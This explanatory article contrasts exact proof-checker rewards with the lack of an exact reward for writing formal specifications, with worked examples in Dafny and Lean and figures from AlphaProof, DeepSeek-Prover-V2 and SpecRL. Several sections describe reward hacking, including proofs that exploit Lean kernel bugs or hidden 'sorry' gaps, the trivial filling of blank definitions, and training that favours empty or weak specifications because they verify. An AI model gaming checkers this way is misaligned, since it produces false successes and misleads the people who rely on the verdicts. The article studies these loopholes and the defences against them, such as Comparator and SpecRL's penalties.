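# Why proof search has an exact training reward and specification writing does not

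## Specifications, proofs and the reward a checker gives

A formal specification states, in a language with exact rules, what a program must do or what a theorem claims. Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification on every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Specialists used to do all of this slowly by hand, but language models now do some of it. Developers can train a model to write proofs by running its attempts through a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects a claimed proof using very little computation. No comparable program decides whether a specification matches what its author wanted, and researchers disagree about how much this limits models' ability to write specifications.

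### A method that returns the maximum

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to write specifications, gives the example of `Max`, a method that returns the largest number in an array. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The *implementation* is the code itself, which loops through the array, keeps the largest number so far in a variable `m`, and returns `m` at the end. If the array is empty, the code returns −1.

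A specification consists of a *precondition*, which states what must hold of the input, and a *postcondition*, which states what must hold of the output. In Dafny, the precondition follows the word `requires` and the postcondition follows `ensures`. For `Max`, the precondition is `a.Length > 0`, meaning that the array has at least one element, and the postcondition is that `m` is at least as large as every element of the array.

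A *proof* is an argument that every run of the code from a permitted input ends in a permitted output. Dafny's users rarely write a full proof. The verifier turns the code and its clauses into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver, which needs hints for the hard parts of the proof. For a loop, the usual hint is an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass (here, that `m` is at least as large as everything read so far). In Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians also use, proofs are more explicit. A human or machine writes a series of commands called tactics, each of which reduces the goal to simpler goals. A core program called the kernel then checks the finished proof.

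Dafny accepts `Max` with the specification above. For the input [3,1,4,1,5], the right answer is 5, but a method that returned 100 would also satisfy the specification, because 100 is at least as large as every element.

This isn't always a mistake. A lecture file from the University of Utah contains a `Max` method with the same single postcondition, and the method that calls it there needs only the lower bound on the result that this postcondition guarantees. But Dafny can't verify a caller that needs the result to be an element of the array, even if the loop is correct, because it checks callers against the specification of the method they call and ignores its code. According to the official Dafny guide, the proof shows that the code matches the annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

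Huang and colleagues repair the specification by dropping the precondition and using three postconditions:

- `a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1`: on an empty array the result is −1.
- `a.Length > 0 ==> m in a[..]`: on any other array the result is one of the elements. This is the clause that excludes 100.
- The original clause stays: the result is at least as large as every element.

The repaired version also takes more work to prove. The old loop invariant does not imply that `m` is an element of the array, so someone has to find one that does.

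### Specifications as sets of permitted behaviour

We can treat a specification $S$ as the set of input-output pairs it permits. A pair $(x, y)$ belongs to $S$ if the precondition fails on $x$, or if the postcondition holds for $x$ and $y$. The weak `Max` specification therefore contains ([3,1,4,1,5], 5) and ([3,1,4,1,5], 100), but not ([3,1,4,1,5], 3). It also contains the empty array paired with any number, such as ([ ], 99), because the precondition excludes empty arrays. Huang and colleagues call that precondition "too strong", but excluding too many inputs only adds pairs to $S$, so it is another way for a specification to permit too much.

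Two other sets matter. Let $P$ be the pairs that the program actually produces, and $I$ the pairs that the person who wants the program would accept. Then:

- $S$ is **too weak** if $S \not\subseteq I$: it permits some behaviour the person did not intend.
- $S$ is **too strict** if $I \not\subseteq S$: it forbids some behaviour the person did intend.
- $S$ is **faithful** if $S = I$.

A specification can be too weak and too strict at once. "Return the first element" permits 3 for [3,1,4,1,5] and forbids 5.

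The verifier establishes that $P \subseteq S$, a check that does not involve $I$. Suppose the loop in `Max` has a bug and stops one element early, so that it returns 4 for [3,1,4,1,5]. The specification "the largest of all elements but the last" describes this code exactly, and the verifier accepts it, even though the specification is wrong. The verifier rejects the same code under the repaired specification, as it should. A rejection is ambiguous, however, since it may come from a bug in the code, a specification that is too strict, or a true claim that the solver could not prove with the hints it had.

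If the program is correct and each input has exactly one right output, then $P = I$, and acceptance shows that the specification is not too strict. The specification could still be too weak.

The assumption of one right output can also fail, because several outputs may be valid for a single input (Lahiri 2026, *Intent Formalization*). If someone asks for the position of the largest element in [5,1,5], counting from 0, both 0 and 2 are valid answers. A specification that exactly matched a program returning 0 would forbid 2, so it would be stricter than the person wanted.

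### "Sound" and "complete"

"Soundness" and "completeness" are the established words for these two directions of fit, but the literature uses them in opposite senses. Huang and colleagues call a specification sound when $P \subseteq S$ and complete when $S \subseteq P$. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, have a model write the same specification in two deliberately different notations and compare the results. They call a specification sound when $S \subseteq I$ and complete when $I \subseteq S$. The weak `Max` specification is therefore "sound but incomplete" in *SpecRL*'s terms and "complete but unsound" in those of Dai and colleagues.

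Both uses of "soundness" make sense, because people who think of a specification as a description of code want it to be true of everything the code does, while people who think of it as a filter want it to reject all incorrect code.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, treats a specification as a filter on programs. It compares the programs that satisfy a model's specification with those that satisfy a reference specification that people have checked. One task is to remove the element at position `k` from an array, where the reference precondition is that `k` be smaller than the array's length. If a model writes "smaller than the length minus one", its specification is too weak, because programs that mishandle the last position still satisfy it. Ye and colleagues call this unsound. They use "incomplete" for a specification that is too strict,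 such as one with the precondition "smaller than the length plus one", which demands correct behaviour at a position that doesn't exist.

| Work | Compares the specification with | "Sound" means | "Complete" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | the existing code | not too strict | not too weak |
| Lahiri | the intended behaviour | not too strict | not too weak |
| Dai and colleagues | the intended behaviour | not too weak | not too strict |
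| Ye and colleagues | a reference specification | not too weak | not too strict |

In the row for Huang and colleagues, "too strict" and "too weak" are relative to the code, so they match the definitions above only where the code does what the person wanted.

### Learning from a checker's verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For proofs, the score can simply be the checker's verdict. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover for Lean trained with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified and 0 otherwise. In every iteration, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 theorems, and Lean checked all 8,192 without a human reader.

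Their training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will do, and reward the model for beating the prediction. The group-relative method does without the second network and compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of attempt $i$ is

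$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. (The full objective also limits how far a single update can move the model.)

Suppose that 8 of 32 proofs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each successful proof gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. If the theorem is harder and only 2 of 32 pass, a success gets about 3.87 and a failure about -0.26. The group mean acts as a measure of difficulty, so the model is rewarded more for a success and penalized less for a failure when few attempts pass.

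If all 32 proofs pass, or none does, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) describes. According to the same paper, the estimate also depends on how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing by 31 instead of 32 in that calculation would change the 1.73 above to 1.70, and the difference is larger in small groups. Groups with uniform rewards are a bigger problem in practice. Ren and colleagues selected theorems that were hard for their model but within its reach, and *APR* (2026) describes a variant of the method that keeps sampling until it fills a batch with problems on which some attempts succeed and some fail.

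A single verdict on a long proof is crude, because the procedure applies the same advantage to every word. If the tenth step is fatal, the nine good steps before it are penalized as much as the error. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use Lean's report of where a proof first goes wrong. They keep the 1-or-0 reward for the whole proof and add a separate score for each tactic, counting everything from the first error onward as failed. With 64 attempts per problem, this training raised one 7-billion-parameter prover's score from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a benchmark made up largely of competition problems, but left its score on the college-level ProofNet almost unchanged (19.1% before, 19.0% after). The gain is modest, but it required no human labels.

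All of this depends on someone having fixed the theorem beforehand, because the kernel only checks that a proof establishes the statement it is given. For high-stakes cases such as prize competitions, the Lean reference manual recommends a tool that takes the statement from a file written in a trusted environment, replays the proof through the kernel, and confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the file. If the model also writes the statement, the arithmetic above still works, but it rewards any specification that verifies. Suppose a group of candidate specifications for `Max` contains both the weak version and the repaired one, each with the invariants it needs. Both verify, so they get the same reward of 1 and the same advantage.

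### Three tasks under one name

Researchers speak of "generating specifications" for at least three jobs, which differ in what the result has to match.

One task is to write a specification from a description of what somebody wants. Lahiri calls this intent formalization and gives the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates" as an example. For [1,2,3,2,4], the person may want [1,2,3,4], with one copy of each number, or [1,3,4], with every repeated number removed. The description fits both, and only the person can say which one they want. The target is $I$, but the text the model receives may not determine it.

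For a specification of existing code, the target is $P$, and running the program shows which pairs belong to $P$. Huang and colleagues give their model a Dafny method stripped of its clauses and invariants, and the model has to supply new ones without changing the code. They build part of their reward from runs of the program. However, a specification recovered from buggy code will describe the bug. Huang and colleagues say that their measures concern how tightly a specification fits the implementation, and that they do not infer intentions absent from the code.

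Kim and Yun describe translating a theorem statement from ordinary mathematical language into a formal one as the stage of theorem proving that comes before the search for a proof. The mathematician has normally already written down the complete claim, and the translation has to preserve all of it. A theorem need not have inputs and outputs, but its translation can still be weaker than the original if it adds a hypothesis. If nothing satisfies that hypothesis, the theorem is trivially provable, just as any program meets a specification whose precondition is always false.

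This last task is usually called autoformalization. Lahiri distinguishes it from intent formalization, arguing that a request for software is inherently incomplete. Dai and colleagues use "autoformalization" for writing program specifications from descriptions, so the term alone does not show which of the two tasks a paper is about.

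## The argument that specification writing has no exact reward

The case for expecting mathematical training to add little to a model's skill at writing specifications rests on five premises, which come from different authors:

1. A proof checker's verdict is cheap and exact. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker".
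2. Models improve most at tasks whose results are easy to verify. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, calls this "verifier's law" in the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*.
3. In proof search the statement is a fixed input, so the reward never depends on whether that statement is faithful. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, trained Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof on machine-translated statements. They count each one as a useful exercise "regardless of its fidelity to the original natural-language problem".
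4. Verifying code against a specification exposes a specification that is too strict for the code, but lets through one that demands nothing. In Dafny the emptiest postcondition is `ensures true`.
5. Only the person who wants the program can say whether its specification is right. In Lahiri's words, there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source that gives the right verdict on every candidate answer.

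If all five hold, developers can train proof search directly on the result they want, and they can't do the same for specification writing.

The difference matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Kleppmann cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and proving them correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. If models take over that work, he expects the hard part to become knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

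### Can a model fool the checker?

The usual objection to the first premise is that proof assistants can be deliberately fooled. A mathematician wants to know about mistakes in a proof, but a model in training earns the same reward for a real proof as for a file that tricks Lean into reporting success. The Lean manual's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

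Published results already include false successes. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the prover whose reward of 1 or 0 came from Lean, had at least three, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). Lean's users write `sorry` to leave a gap in a proof, and Lean normally warns them about it. In these three cases, a `sorry` that Lean had generated internally combined with a second error, and the warning never appeared. The prover got credit for one problem on MiniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate competition, although no theorem had passed the kernel in the ordinary way. These three proofs don't establish that the model learned to exploit the errors in training. Still, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using the strictest available verification in training rewards, on the grounds that provers will exploit any loophole that earns reward.

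Another loophole is a tactic called `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and has the kernel accept the result without checking it. A proof that uses it therefore depends on the whole compiler being correct, and people have used compiler bugs to prove `False`, from which every other statement follows.

The reply to the objection is to harden the checker. The organization that develops Lean built a tool called Comparator for competitions between AI provers, and Lean's manual recommends it for high-stakes cases. According to its documentation, Comparator matches the statement and replays the proof. It also compiles the submission in a sandbox, to contain any malicious code, and rejects any proof that relies on axioms outside a permitted list, which excludes `native_decide`. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark in which models try to prove conjectures, accepts only proofs that pass Comparator,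 which it runs in a separate container from the model.

*OEIS Open* (2026) compares two such checkers, Comparator and the independent tool SafeVerify, on everything that the language model Claude Opus 4.8 submitted for 492 conjectures, and finds that they agree almost completely. Comparator accepted every solution that SafeVerify had accepted, except for submissions to five conjectures whose Lean statements were defective. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because SafeVerify ran out of resources. When a checker wrongly rejects a proof in training, the model misses one reward, which does much less harm than a loophole it can use repeatedly.

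Comparator still depends on Lean's kernel, and two bugs in the kernel came to light in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), an attacker could use it only from inside the kernel's own process, so it did not affect Comparator. The other, more serious bug was a missing check. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that exploited this bug. The notes for Lean's 28 July release confirm that the exploit worked even through Comparator.

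Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False`, and that the developers pushed a fix one hour after his report. Kumar's file had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel that Comparator can run beside the official one. According to the postmortem, the two kernels had unrelated bugs, and the file exploited both. The Lean developers have since fixed another bug, and nanoda had also accepted the bogus proof that exploited it. They believe that a third kernel, lean4lean, does not have this bug.

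"Virtually impossible" is therefore too strong. But these faults are in the software, not in Lean's logic. Once someone finds one, the developers can fix it, and anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel. With each additional kernel, a false proof must also exploit one more bug to pass. The premise still holds in a qualified form. Running a hardened checker takes little compute, and its verdict is very nearly exact, provided that someone trustworthy wrote the statement.

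Comparator's documentation gives an example of what happens without that proviso. A challenge may leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in. Suppose the challenge is to prove that the Riemann hypothesis, another famous open problem, is equivalent to a blank, which the organizers expect the solver to fill with "true" or "false". The solver can instead fill it with the Riemann hypothesis itself. The solver then only has to prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, which takes one line, and the solution passes every formal check. Lean's documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a human, to look at every solution in which the solver supplied a definition.

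### Verifier's law, condition by condition

According to verifier's law, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei gives Sudoku as an example of a task that is slow to solve but quick to check. A new diet is the reverse, since anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but testing the idea on a population would take years. He divides verifiability into five conditions, which proofs and specifications meet to different degrees.

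| Condition | Proof of a given statement | Specification written from a request |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees which answers are good | Yes, given the axioms | Often not, since the same request can mean different things |
| Fast: a verdict takes seconds | Usually | No, if a person has to read the specification |
| Scalable: many verdicts at the same time | Yes | Only as far as there are people who know what the user wants |
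| Low noise: the verdict tracks quality closely | Yes, apart from checker bugs and resource limits | Readers overlook errors, and automatic scores measure something else |
| Continuous: answers to one problem are easy to rank | No, a proof passes or fails | In principle, but the ranking depends on what the user wants |

Specifications do worst on speed and scale. Lean checked 8,192 candidate proofs in one training iteration of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A person who spent one minute on each of that many specifications would need about 137 hours, and would have to repeat the work at the next iteration.

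Specifications fail the condition of objective truth more badly for some tasks than for others. The text of a theorem or the behaviour of existing code usually determines what the specification should say, so people disagree mainly about requests such as "remove duplicates".

Proofs do not meet the condition of continuous reward, but reinforcement learning on proofs works anyway. Wei notes that most benchmarks do not meet it either, and that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score. Specifications have a natural order that proofs lack. If two specifications permit everything the user intends, the one that permits fewer other results is better, which is why the repaired `Max` is better than the original. But the order is only partial. Suppose another specification for `Max` requires the result to be both the largest element and positive. It forbids −2, the right answer for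 [−5, −2], whereas the original permits 100 for [3,1,4,1,5]. Which specification is worse depends on how the user intends to use the method.

The law is a rule of thumb. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. He adds that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. This weakens the inference, because if researchers seldom measure progress on hard-to-verify tasks, we can't tell from benchmark results how slow that progress is.

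Proof search fits the law well. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the prover Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and that two others, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12. These results support the law's prediction for verifiable tasks but don't test its prediction for other tasks. The law also concerns only training on the task itself, so it doesn't rule out that a model trained on proofs gets better at writing specifications as a side effect.

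### Where provers get their statements

A prover needs a large supply of formal statements to train on, and mathematicians have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language. Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about 1 million problems into Lean, sampling several translations of each, which produced around 80 million formal statements. This took about 100,000 days of processor time, compared with about 80,000 for AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning.

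Many of the translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, a panel of about three Lean experts checked the system's translations of 50 Olympiad problems and found 60% correct. The rate was 64% on 50 Putnam problems and 33% on Olympiad combinatorics. These are all hard competition problems, so the error rate across the training statements may have been different.

The errors did little damage because AlphaProof's task was to settle each formal statement, whether or not it matched the original. For each attempt, a scheduling program randomly assigned it to prove or disprove the statement. For example, the claim that $n - 1$ is less than $n$ for every whole number $n$ becomes false if it is carelessly translated into Lean's natural numbers. Subtraction there stops at zero, so $0 - 1$ equals 0, which is not less than 0. A model that finds this counterexample has correctly disproved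 the formal statement, and Lean confirms it. The model has learned something true about Lean, even though it has not disproved the mathematician's original claim.

AlphaProof's reward also differed slightly from a plain 1 or 0. Each tactic subtracted one point, which favoured short proofs, and the network learned only from attempts that ended in a verified proof or disproof. The scheduler dropped a statement once AlphaProof disproved it and gave lower priority to statements that AlphaProof proved every time. Mistranslations that were trivially false or trivially true therefore took up little of the training, but no step in the procedure compared a statement with the problem it came from.

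Provers can also be trained on far fewer statements. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes ABEL, a prover that performed about as well as the best systems of its time after reinforcement learning on only 244 formal statements. A training statement needs to be the right difficulty for the model, and an unfaithful statement can meet that requirement as well as a faithful one.

Faithfulness matters when people want to know whether a prover has solved a particular problem. For the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Benchmark problems should be translated as carefully, but they aren't always. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) recounts that Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh audited the Lean version of MiniF2F and found systematic discrepancies between the formal statements and the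 problems in words. A prover can therefore earn a point on that benchmark for proving a theorem that differs from the original problem. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on a corrected version.

They did train their translation model for faithfulness, but only on problems for which a trusted Lean version already existed. Experts had translated about 2,500 problems by hand to start the process. The model then produced its own translations, and a version of AlphaProof with a small computing budget tried to prove each one equivalent to the trusted version. Successful translations, along with the reasoning that led to them, went back into the training data, which grew from about 7,000 examples to about 70,000. The small budget is useful for a logical reason: any two provable statements are equivalent, so a strong enough prover could "match" two unrelated theorems by proving both. (Other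 teams score translations with a second language model as judge.)

### The term that cannot be computed

The two rewards can stand side by side. Let $s$ be the given statement and $\pi$ a candidate proof. As before, $S$ is what a specification permits and $I$ what the user would accept. Writing $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise,

$$R_{\text{proof}}(\pi) = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the checker accepts } \pi \text{ as a proof of } s\big]$$

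$$R_{\text{spec}}(S) = \mathbf{1}\big[\,S = \underbrace{I}_{\text{not available to any program}}\big]$$

Everything in the first line is a file on a computer, but $I$ in the second line is not. If somebody wrote $I$ down formally, comparing $S$ with it would be another proof problem, like AlphaProof's equivalence checks, and models are good at those, but that formal version of $I$ would already be the specification we wanted the model to write.

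A verifier can instead compute a third quantity, $\mathbf{1}[P \subseteq S]$, where $P$ is the behaviour of the code. This is a proxy reward, a score that stands in for a verdict on faithfulness. With `ensures true` and no precondition, $S$ contains every input-output pair, so $P \subseteq S$ holds whatever the code returns.

The proxy can even push a model away from good specifications, because those are harder to prove. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at specifying `Max`. In 16 of them it writes `ensures true`, and all 16 verify. In the other 16 it writes the repaired specification, but finds the loop invariants that the proof needs in only 4. The mean reward is 20/32 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Under the group-relative method, each verified attempt gets an advantage of about 0.77 and each failed one about −1.29. The average advantage is +0.77 for the empty specification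 and −0.77 for the repaired one, so training makes the empty specification more likely. In practice, models learn to exploit weak specifications.

A weak postcondition is harder to spot than an empty one. Lahiri discusses a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a method returning the elements common to two arrays. It requires every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and it forbids repeats. A method that always returns an empty list satisfies both clauses. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes this by also requiring every common element to appear in the result.

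Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but an automatic test found the flaw. The fifth premise claims both that users have the final say on what they want and that a person who reads a formal specification will judge correctly whether it matches that wish. The first claim is hard to dispute when several programs would fit the request. The reviewers' mistake shows that the second can fail even for experts. Users can judge individual cases, such as whether [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3], more reliably than they can judge a page of logical formulas.

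### A strong and a weak version of the claim

People who say that specification writing "has no reward" could be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that nothing computable tracks faithfulness well enough to improve a model. The weak claim is that no reward is both easy to compute and exact, although rewards that are easier to compute or less exact may still help.

Brando Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, comes closest to the strong version of the argument. He proposes that the verifier check the answer while the human checks the question, and writes that knowing what we want "is the part we may not be able to outsource". This claim is tentative and concerns how people and machines should divide the work, not whether training can make a model better at writing down what a person has already decided.

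Lahiri holds the weak version of the argument. He says that only the user can validate a specification, but he still calls for automatic scores based on tests and deliberate errors, comparisons between code and documentation, and sparing use of the user's time. Kleppmann is even less worried. He imagines AI agents translating between formal and natural language, and considers the loss of subtleties in translation "a manageable risk". He also points out that writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, though this matters less once machines write the proofs.

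The five premises support only the weak version, that specification writing has no exact reward. Concluding that it has no useful reward requires a further premise, that models learn nothing from inexact rewards. AlphaProof's translation model is a counterexample to that premise in mathematics, at least where experts had supplied trusted statements. For programs, Lahiri cites a system that used approximate scores to filter machine-written specifications and proofs for the Rust programming language, then trained on what remained. It reached 3.6 times the proof accuracy of GPT-4o working without examples. This result shows that imperfect scores can select useful training data, but because the gain was in writing proofs, it does not show whether such scores make a model's specifications more faithful.

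Wei's essay suggests why the work required may also be less than the table implies. People can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance, as when a teacher prepares an answer key or a programmer writes tests with good coverage. They then do that work once per problem instead of once per attempt. In an iteration with 256 problems and 32 attempts at each, somebody would have to record the intended behaviour for each problem, and a program could score all 8,192 attempts against those 256 records. How much a model learns from these scores depends on how often they are wrong, and on whether training leads the model to the cases where they are wrong.

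## Tests and deliberate errors as a substitute reward

A test case records a small piece of intent in a form that a program can read. If someone writes down that `Max` should return 5 for [3,1,4,1,5], they put that pair in $I$. Because the input has only one right answer, they also exclude from $I$ every pair that gives it a different output. A computer can then check whether a specification permits the right pair and forbids the wrong ones, even though nobody has written down all of $I$.

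This is the best argument that developers can train specification writing by reward. People judge single examples well, programmers already write tests for other purposes, and tests can score a specification before any code exists. A specification that forbids nine wrong answers out of ten scores higher than one that forbids three, so a model can improve in steps. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, credits much of the progress in code generation to benchmarks that score programs with hidden tests, and hopes for similar benchmarks for specifications. *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) recommends that programmers test code and specification against each other on concrete runs, improve both, and only then attempt a proof if they need more assurance.

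### Scoring a specification against test cases

Lahiri's measure starts from a set $T$ of test cases $(i, o)$, each an input with its correct output. It has two parts:

- **Correctness:** the specification must permit every pair in $T$. If it forbids one, it is too strict.
- **Completeness:** a program alters the outputs in $T$ to produce a set $T'$ of wrong pairs $(i, o')$. The score is the share of them that the specification forbids:

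$$\text{completeness}(S) = \frac{|\{(i, o') \in T' : (i, o') \notin S\}|}{|T'|}$$

A specification needs to do well on both correctness and completeness. `ensures true` permits every correct pair but has a completeness of 0. `ensures false` would forbid every altered pair, but it fails on correctness because it permits nothing.

Lahiri prefers scoring specifications with tests and deliberate errors to requiring logical equivalence with a hidden reference specification. The equivalence requirement would give a nearly correct specification a score of zero, the same as an empty one.

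If a postcondition is ordinary executable code, a program can compute the score by running it on each pair. Dafny specifications often can't be run, because they contain claims about infinitely many values or mention "ghost" variables that exist only for the proof. Lahiri therefore has the verifier evaluate them symbolically. He removes the body of the method and puts the values of one test case in its place. For the method that returns the elements common to two arrays, the result looks like this in outline:

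```
method SharedElements(a, b) returns (result)
  ensures ...            // the specification being scored
{
  assume a == [3,4,5,6] and b == [5,7,4,10];
  result := [4,5];       // the correct output
}
```

If Dafny verifies this method, the specification permits the correct pair. Lahiri then changes the last line to give a wrong output and runs the verifier again, and this time verification should fail. It does fail with [6], because 6 is not in both arrays, but it succeeds with [4] or [5], although each of these leaves out a common element. In this way the automatic test revealed the weakness in the specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", and gave it a score of 0.6.

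Lahiri applied the measure to Dafny specifications, most of them written by GPT-4, for 153 simple programming problems. Each problem had three test cases, and he used up to five altered outputs per test. His tool produced usable results for 64 of the problems. With a few exceptions, specifications that reviewers had called strong scored above 0.66 and those they had called weak scored below it. The exceptions included at least three specifications that the reviewers had overrated. One was for a method that computes the largest difference between any two elements of a list. Like the weak `Max` specification, it required only that the result be at least as large as every difference.

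Three of the other exceptions were good specifications that failed on correctness because someone had miscopied test cases from Python to Dafny. In one test case, the cube of 5 was 25. A reward based on that test would have penalized every faithful specification.

Many of the 89 missing problems failed because the tool could not parse the files, but others were hard to verify. To confirm that 97 is prime, the solver has to try every possible divisor up to 96, which it does not do automatically. A recursive definition, such as one that counts the `true` values in an array, has to be unfolded once per element. The verifier may also fail to prove something that is true, and for an altered pair this failure looks like a rejection. Lahiri therefore tests altered outputs only after the verifier has proved all the correct ones. The two proofs differ in a single value, so he conjectures that if the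 proof succeeds for the correct pair and fails for the altered one, the specification forbids the altered pair.

A harder problem is that an altered output may be correct. If the request is for the position of the largest element in [5,1,5], both 0 and 2 are valid answers. Suppose the test expects 0 and the altered output is 2. A faithful specification permits the altered pair and loses credit, while one that demands the first such position is too strict but rejects the pair and gets full credit. Lahiri's main response is to report completeness as a fraction, so that one such pair does not make a specification fail outright. That is enough for a benchmark, but in training the too-strict specification would still receive a higher reward than the faithful one, and the model would learn to write it.

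### SpecRL: outputs obtained by running the code

Lahiri's tests came with the problems. Huang and colleagues wanted to train a model on thousands of programs that had no suitable tests, so their system, SpecRL, makes its own. It prepares a fixed set of altered pairs for each program before training begins:

1. It selects one method from a Dafny file and turns the specification in the dataset into an executable check of whether an input-output pair belongs to $S$.
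2. A language model proposes inputs, five by default, including boundary cases and inputs that the precondition excludes.
3. SpecRL runs the method on these inputs and records the outputs.
4. A language model proposes wrong outputs, three per input by default, choosing errors that a weak specification is likely to miss.
5. SpecRL runs the check from step 1 on the altered pairs. A language model then looks for wrong behaviour that might still escape, and if it finds any, SpecRL repeats steps 2 to 4 with those weaknesses in the prompt.

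The methods are deterministic, so the code can produce only the recorded output. This solves the problem of several valid outputs, but only by treating the output the program happens to return as the one right answer.

For `Max`, Huang and colleagues give four altered pairs. The table applies them to three specifications. The first is the weak one from the dataset. The second, a stronger one, drops the precondition and requires the result for a non-empty array to be one of its elements. The third is the full repair, which also specifies the result for an empty array.

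| Input | Real output | Altered output | Weak | Stronger | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 5 | 14 (the sum) | permits | forbids | forbids |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 5 | 100 | permits | forbids | forbids |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 5 | 3 | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | permits | permits | forbids |
| **Share forbidden** | | | **1/4** | **3/4** | **4/4** |

During training, the model writes eight candidate sets of specifications and invariants for each program. Each candidate earns 0.05 if SpecRL can extract Dafny code from the answer, another 0.15 if the code compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. Only a candidate that verifies can earn the rest, 0.50 times the share of altered pairs that its specification forbids. The weak `Max` therefore earns 0.625, the stronger version 0.875 and the repaired one 1.

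Two rules guard against cheating. A candidate scores 0 if it changes the code or contains an `assume` statement, which tells Dafny to take something as true without proof. It also scores 0 if its specification is empty, such as `ensures true`. Otherwise, an empty specification that verifies would score 0.50, more than the 0.20 for a good specification that compiles but lacks the right invariants.

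The same gap remains for specifications that are weak without being empty. In the earlier example of 32 attempts at `Max`, the repaired specification verified in only 4 of its 16 attempts. Under SpecRL's rules, the 16 empty specifications earn nothing, so the repaired ones have the higher average reward. If those 16 attempts use the weak specification instead, they average 0.625, while the repaired half averages 0.40 because 12 of its 16 attempts earn only 0.20. Training on that group would still make the weak specification more likely. The repaired version earns more on average once the model can prove it more than about 53% of the time. With a reward of 1 for verification and 0 otherwise, it could never earn more than a weak specification that always verifies.

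### What the training achieved

Huang and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 4,389 programs that an earlier project had translated from Python. They used another 274 programs to choose among saved versions of each model. The main test was a separate set of 232 longer programs based on programming contests, in which methods often call one another.

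They compared SpecRL with two baselines. One was the starting model, which had learned only by imitating Dafny examples (supervised fine-tuning). The other was reinforcement learning with the same first three stages, but with an all-or-nothing reward at the end for a specification that implies a reference specification, after the earlier system Re:Form. The results for the largest models, with eight attempts per program, were:

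| Training | Verifies | Altered pairs forbidden | Implies the reference specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 11.21% | 21.35% | 6.47% |
| Reference-based reward | 14.22% | 19.98% | 7.76% |
| SpecRL | 16.81% | 27.00% | 9.05% |

The abstract reports these gains over supervised training as relative increases of 49.96% for verification and 26.46% for completeness. In absolute terms, the model verified 39 of the 232 programs (about one in six) instead of 26, and the share of altered pairs forbidden rose by 5.65 percentage points.

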